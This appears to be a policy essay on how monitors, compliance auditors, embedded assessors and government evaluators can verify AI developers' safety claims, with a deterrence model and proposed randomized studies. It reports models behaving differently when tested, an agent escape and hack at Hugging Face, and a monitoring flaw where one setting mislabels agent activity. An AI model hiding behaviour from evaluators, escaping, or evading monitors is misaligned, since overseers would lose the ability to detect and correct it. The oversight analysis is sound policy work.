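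A confidential report to an authority avoids much of the conflict between secrecy and disclosure. An employee can tell the attorney general that a new model violates a safety commitment without telling competitors how the model works, and SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. The public then has to trust the office to act, because officials can easily ignore a report that nobody else can see, as Ugandan administrators could with reports from park staff. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, with the details removed. If the summary includes how many reports led to an investigation, outsiders can ask about the rest.

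## Which AI safety claims each kind of monitor can check

Anyone can find out whether a developer published a report on time, but only a few employees may know whether a particular security filter was running last week. The evidence on monitoring therefore applies much better to some safety claims than to others. Most claims are of five types: that the company published a document, that it ran a test before release, that a risk is below a threshold, that its internal security or use of its own models follows the rules, or that it will act in a stated way later.

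### Five types of claim

A company's claim to have published a safety framework is the easiest to check. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by May 2025 (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*), and the count was still twelve that December. Anyone can repeat the count, and access to the companies' offices would add little. But the agreement to publish was voluntary, so nobody could force companies that had not published a framework to do so.

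A test leaves records inside the company but often none outside it. Google told critics of its updated Deep Think model that it had run additional tests, but they had no way to check. The employees who ran the tests would know whether they took place, and an auditor could compare the dates in the logs with the release date. Outside evaluators sometimes get early access to a model, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that they have mostly tested a version of it remotely. They can confirm that their own tests took place, but not that the company's did.

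Even a test that certainly took place may not show that a risk is below a threshold. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for long periods, and outsiders could read its reasoning and experiment with the released model. Staff and auditors could also see the raw results, but better access does not help if the threshold is vague. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first Preparedness Framework as "speculative", so a reviewer with every internal document might still have been unable to tell whether a model had crossed one.

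Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. According to Charnock and colleagues, the share of cases in which the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also note that bad behaviour can be visible partway through training and then disappear from view, so an assessor who can examine earlier versions of a model has a better chance of catching it than one who sees only the final one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) may therefore be too pessimistic in arguing that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem of models behaving differently when tested.

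Claims about internal security and internal use are the hardest for outsiders to check. In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. It found that changing a single setting would mislabel an agent's activity and make the monitors much less likely to look at it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Without METR's access, outsiders might first have learned of the flaw from an escape like the one at Hugging Face.

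Nobody can verify a promise about future conduct until it falls due, but a precise promise with a date is easy to check afterwards. In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep this promise just by signing a contract. Another pledge is even weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, so a company could claim to have kept this pledge even if the committee never met.

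Checking a claim is only part of holding a company to it. Rost uses a three-part account of accountability: somebody can observe the conduct, a competent body can make the organisation justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration has all three for medical devices that use AI, because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can later order a recall. Outside monitors of AI developers can help with observation, but they cannot compel an answer.

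| Claim and example | What outside monitors can see | What staff can see | What auditors with full access can see | Who has a reason to look | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company published a document (safety frameworks promised by twenty companies) | Whether it exists, its date and its contents | Why it is late or thin | Earlier drafts | Campaign groups, journalists | The company, or an authority if a law requires the document |
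| It ran a test before release (Google's extra tests of Deep Think) | The company's statement, and sometimes a system card | Whether the test took place, and when | Dated logs and results | Safety staff, evaluators, rivals | The company, or California's attorney general if its framework promises the test |
| A risk is below a threshold (OpenAI on the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex) | Published reasoning and the released model | Raw results and internal disagreements | Raw results, earlier versions of the model and new tests | Researchers, rivals, the board | Management and the board, or the attorney general if the claim is misleading |
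| Internal security or use follows the rules (Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents) | Traces of a leak or escape | The systems they work on | Live systems, including how they fail | Security staff, companies that an escaped agent might hack | Management, or the attorney general if the rules are in the framework |
| It will act in a stated way later (six companies hiring auditors) | Whether it met the deadline | Plans and budgets | Preparations | Campaign groups, legislators | The company, or legislators, who can make the promise binding |

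### Reviews that a company commissions

In a third-party compliance review, an outside firm checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The firm does not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. Anthropic's yearly outside check is a compliance review, and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has also committed to commissioning reviews.

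Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer, including law firms and security auditors. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and with handling clients' confidential information, but know little about the most advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. The more ambitious proposals therefore pair an accounting firm with AI experts.

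The most basic proposal would check very little. An accounting firm would look at public documents and organisation charts, and the company would announce that a review had taken place, but it would not delay any release to wait for the findings. In the most thorough version, reviewers would also see internal reports, interview staff and examine the company's technical systems every year. The company would publish a summary and delay certain steps until it complied in key areas. After either version, a company could truthfully say that an outside firm had reviewed its compliance, so readers need to know which version it used.

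The company picks and pays the reviewer in every version. Homewood and colleagues accept that auditors may go easy on large clients to keep them, but argue that auditors also have a reputation to protect, because firms usually want reputable ones. Whether this makes auditors stricter depends on what clients want them to be known for. Industrial plants in Gujarat chose auditors known for leniency. A developer trying to reassure banks and governments might prefer an auditor known for strictness, but one that only needs to show that it has an auditor might not.

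Making audits compulsory does not necessarily change who chooses the auditor. Charnock and colleagues quote an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with it. This wording appears to leave that choice to the developer.

### Assessors with an employee's access

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with about the same access as an employee who does similar work. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring was the first such assessment. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past part of the monitoring system. METR also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR had no power to order the fix. But Anthropic had invited the criticism, and fixing a bug is far less disruptive than delaying a model.

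In the second assessment, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face hack. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two because they needed more data to answer questions raised by their early drafts. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

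Charnock and colleagues recommend a permanent presence for assessors, public reports at least every quarter, and a way to raise serious concerns with the board. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the assessors' pay could not depend on what they found. These terms would fix much of what went wrong at OpenAI. However, the developer would still decide whether to let assessors in, and it may invite them only when it expects a good report.

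A permanent presence creates a different risk, because assessors who share an office with employees for years may adopt their views. Regulators of nuclear plants and banks reduce this risk by rotating inspectors or restricting the jobs they can take afterwards. Unannounced visits would give a company less time to prepare, but they are hard to arrange when each visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

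### Researchers who need no invitation

Independent researchers can test a publicly available model without an invitation and choose their own questions. But the developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to do either to people who act in good faith within stated limits. The US government's cybersecurity agency already recommends such promises for people who look for software flaws. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal to protect AI researchers similarly, and suggest including a safe harbour in agreements with embedded assessors too.

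A safe harbour makes checking less risky for researchers but doesn't give them access to any new information. It would help a researcher show that a released model still answers questions about biological weapons, but not find out whether the developer knew that before release.

Researchers also need computing power. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that academics often depend on corporate partnerships to use it. Researchers may hesitate to embarrass a partner whose computers they need for their next project, so public or charitable funding for computing would make a safe harbour more useful.

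### Government evaluators

Several proposals before the US Congress would take the choice of assessor partly or wholly away from the developer. The most direct is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three current proposals, but note that most of it would take 18 months to take effect.

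The other two proposals, the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, rely on private "independent verification organisations". The think tank Third Way sets out the same choice between public and private evaluators in *Check Before Launch*. Under an earlier House draft, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed the private auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A licence can keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors had certificates too. It matters more whether the developer can choose its own auditor from among those with a licence.

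Anthropic has pitched its own bill, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators therefore couldn't be paid more for a favorable result, but they might still be lenient with a developer to keep its business.

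Public evaluators would avoid that problem, but they need staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a requirement for government approval would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It also argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. An earlier Senate bill would have given evaluators unusually deep access by requiring developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request or face daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

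Government access does not guarantee that the public learns anything. In a September 2026 letter to the president, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models (ARI, 2026). Until the framework is public, outsiders cannot check whether officials follow it.

| Option | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Who lets the assessor in |
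|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer |
| Yearly audit under Illinois' SB 315 | Apparently the developer | Presumably the developer | The developer, which must have an audit |
| Embedded assessment | The developer and assessor, by agreement | Open to agreement, but pay should not depend on findings | The developer |
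| Independent research with a safe harbour | The researchers choose themselves | A university, charity or public fund | Nobody for a public model, and the developer for anything more |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not settled in the reported terms, but the evaluator must register | The developer may pay | The law |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Presumably the government | The law |

### How much publicity has to cost

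The deterrence condition, p(qF + R) ≥ G, can show which of these options would make the most difference. Assume that a developer gains $1 million by breaking a promise (G), that there is a 50% chance of exposure (p), and that an authority acts on one exposed breach in ten (q). Assume also a penalty of $1 million (F), the most that California can seek for a single violation of SB 53. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest loss from publicity (R) that would make compliance pay:

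R ≥ G/p − qF = $1 million/0.5 − 0.1 × $1 million = $1.9 million

Apart from the legal maximum, these inputs are assumptions and not estimates for any real company. Only p and q vary in the table.

| Chance of exposure | R needed if authorities never act | If they act on 10% of exposed breaches | On 50% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.0 million | $9.9 million | $9.5 million | $9.0 million |
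| 25% | $4.0 million | $3.9 million | $3.5 million | $3.0 million |
| 50% | $2.0 million | $1.9 million | $1.5 million | $1.0 million |
| 90% | $1.1 million | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $0.1 million |

A missing document might belong in the bottom row and an internal security lapse in the top row. If so, bad publicity that costs a developer $2 million is enough to make it publish on time, but far too little to make it follow its own security rules.

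Suppose that embedded assessors raise the chance of exposing an internal lapse from 10% to 50%. The loss from publicity needed to deter the lapse then falls from $9.9 million to $1.9 million. If the chance of exposure stayed at 10% but the authorities punished every exposed breach, the loss needed would fall only to $9 million. Access helps more than enforcement here because the penalty is so small. With a $10 million penalty, the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53, punishing every exposed breach would be enough to deter the lapse even with a 10% chance of exposure and no loss from publicity.

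The assessors must also be able to publish, because if the developer can suppress their report, they raise the chance that somebody notices a lapse but hardly change the chance of exposure. If the gain were $20 million, with the original chances and penalty, publicity would have to cost $39.9 million. No study has measured what a developer loses when somebody exposes a false safety claim, so nobody knows which of these figures is realistic.

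### How far villages and factories resemble AI developers

A skipped safety test may never cause harm, and any harm would be spread even more widely than the loss from Java's missing gravel. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but a general worry does not give anyone a personal reason to read a system card. Schemes that rely on ordinary users are therefore likely to disappoint, and the paid monitors of forests and water are a better model.

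Paying monitors works only if there are qualified people to hire. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. In Java, by contrast, an engineer could dig a hole and weigh gravel without having worked for the village head.

Many of the groups that check developers probably depend on the same few donors. Groups that share a donor are less independent of each other than they look, because they may all avoid the same subject or lose their funding at the same time. This weakness is different from elite capture, although a donor who owned shares in a developer could cause both.

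Developers also control most of the evidence, whereas the Chinese factories' readings were public. Unlike gravel, a model may behave better while it is being tested, and a company's internal systems can change within weeks of an assessment. Because there are so few developers, monitors cannot easily tell whether a company did badly or faced a harder problem than its rivals.

The small number of developers has other advantages. Gujarat's regulator had about 20,000 plants to oversee. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the same minimum at the six companies in the White House accord would take only twelve people. A single charity could afford to pay twelve assessors, though they could not check everything and the companies would have to let them in. Developers have also put many of their promises in writing, which gives monitors something definite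 to check.

Publicity may also have more effect in AI. The Chinese complaints worked with very few likes, whereas a serious lapse at OpenAI makes the national news. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of US voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidates in November 2026. An official who ignores a complaint about an AI developer therefore takes a greater political risk than a Ugandan administrator who ignored a report from park staff. However, the public can lose interest quickly, and may never notice an obscure breach.

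The more encouraging experiments seem to apply best to claims about publication and promises with dates. These are most like a factory's emissions reading, because outsiders can verify a breach and point to a clear rule. For internal security and judgements about risk, the closest comparison is Gujarat's auditors, so access alone may not be enough. A lapse in internal security could also do much more damage than a late report.

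### Would audits discourage volunteers?

The road experiment in Java gave some inconclusive evidence that official audits crowd out volunteers. Yet the groups that might be crowded out of monitoring AI developers are asking for audits. In September, ARI (2026) published a letter to US Senate leaders calling for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". The Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm signed it. They evidently do not fear competition from auditors, but the letter does not show that they would keep checking developers once auditors arrived. A group might want audits so that it can spend its money on something else.

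A shortage of people seems a more serious danger than a loss of interest. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from research and pre-release tests to embedded work. If METR's best engineer is embedded at Anthropic, that engineer can't help anyone else, and a confidentiality agreement may limit what the engineer can say publicly about the company. Money for training new assessors would reduce the shortage, but only slowly.

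Audits could also give volunteers more to check, if the published report includes details and not just the fact that an audit took place. For example, a report might reveal that a developer had promised to repair its monitoring by March, and any outsider could then ask in April whether it had.

### Two lotteries that could work with six companies

A watchdog could test whether monitoring prevents breaches by randomly assigning promises, rather than companies, to be monitored. It would list 160 promises that outsiders can check, taken from the leading developers' frameworks and policies and from the White House accord. For a random half of each company's promises, it would tell the company that it will check them on a certain date and publish the result. It would record the others without telling the company. People who do not know which half each promise was in would then judge whether the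 company had kept it. If companies keep 80% of the promises they were told would be checked and 60% of the others, a study of this size would detect the difference about four times in five.

Comparing promises within each company removes the differences between companies, but a developer might neglect the unannounced promises to concentrate on the announced ones, much as US power companies shifted production to plants outside the reporting programme. That would exaggerate the benefit. The watchdog could check whether companies kept fewer of the unannounced promises than of similar ones the year before. If the announcement instead made a developer more careful about all its promises, the study would understate the benefit.

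This method cannot test claims about what happens inside a company, but a staggered introduction of embedded assessments could. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors cover at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend. Qualified assessors are too scarce to start everywhere at once, so a lottery at each of six developers could decide which area they start with, which they add after three months, and which they add after six.

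A separate team would give all three areas the same short tests at the start and again after three months. If the assessments made no difference, the area that went first would have a one-in-three chance of improving the most at any given developer, and a less than 2% chance of doing so at five or more of the six. Six developers could therefore be enough to detect an effect if it were large and appeared at almost all of them.

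The study would probably understate what assessors achieve, because staff in areas awaiting assessment might prepare for their turn and the short tests might prompt some repairs. The test team would also have to report a dangerous flaw immediately, even in an area whose assessment had not begun. Most importantly, the developers would have to agree to publication before the lottery. If they could decide after seeing the results, the public would hear mostly about the companies that did well.
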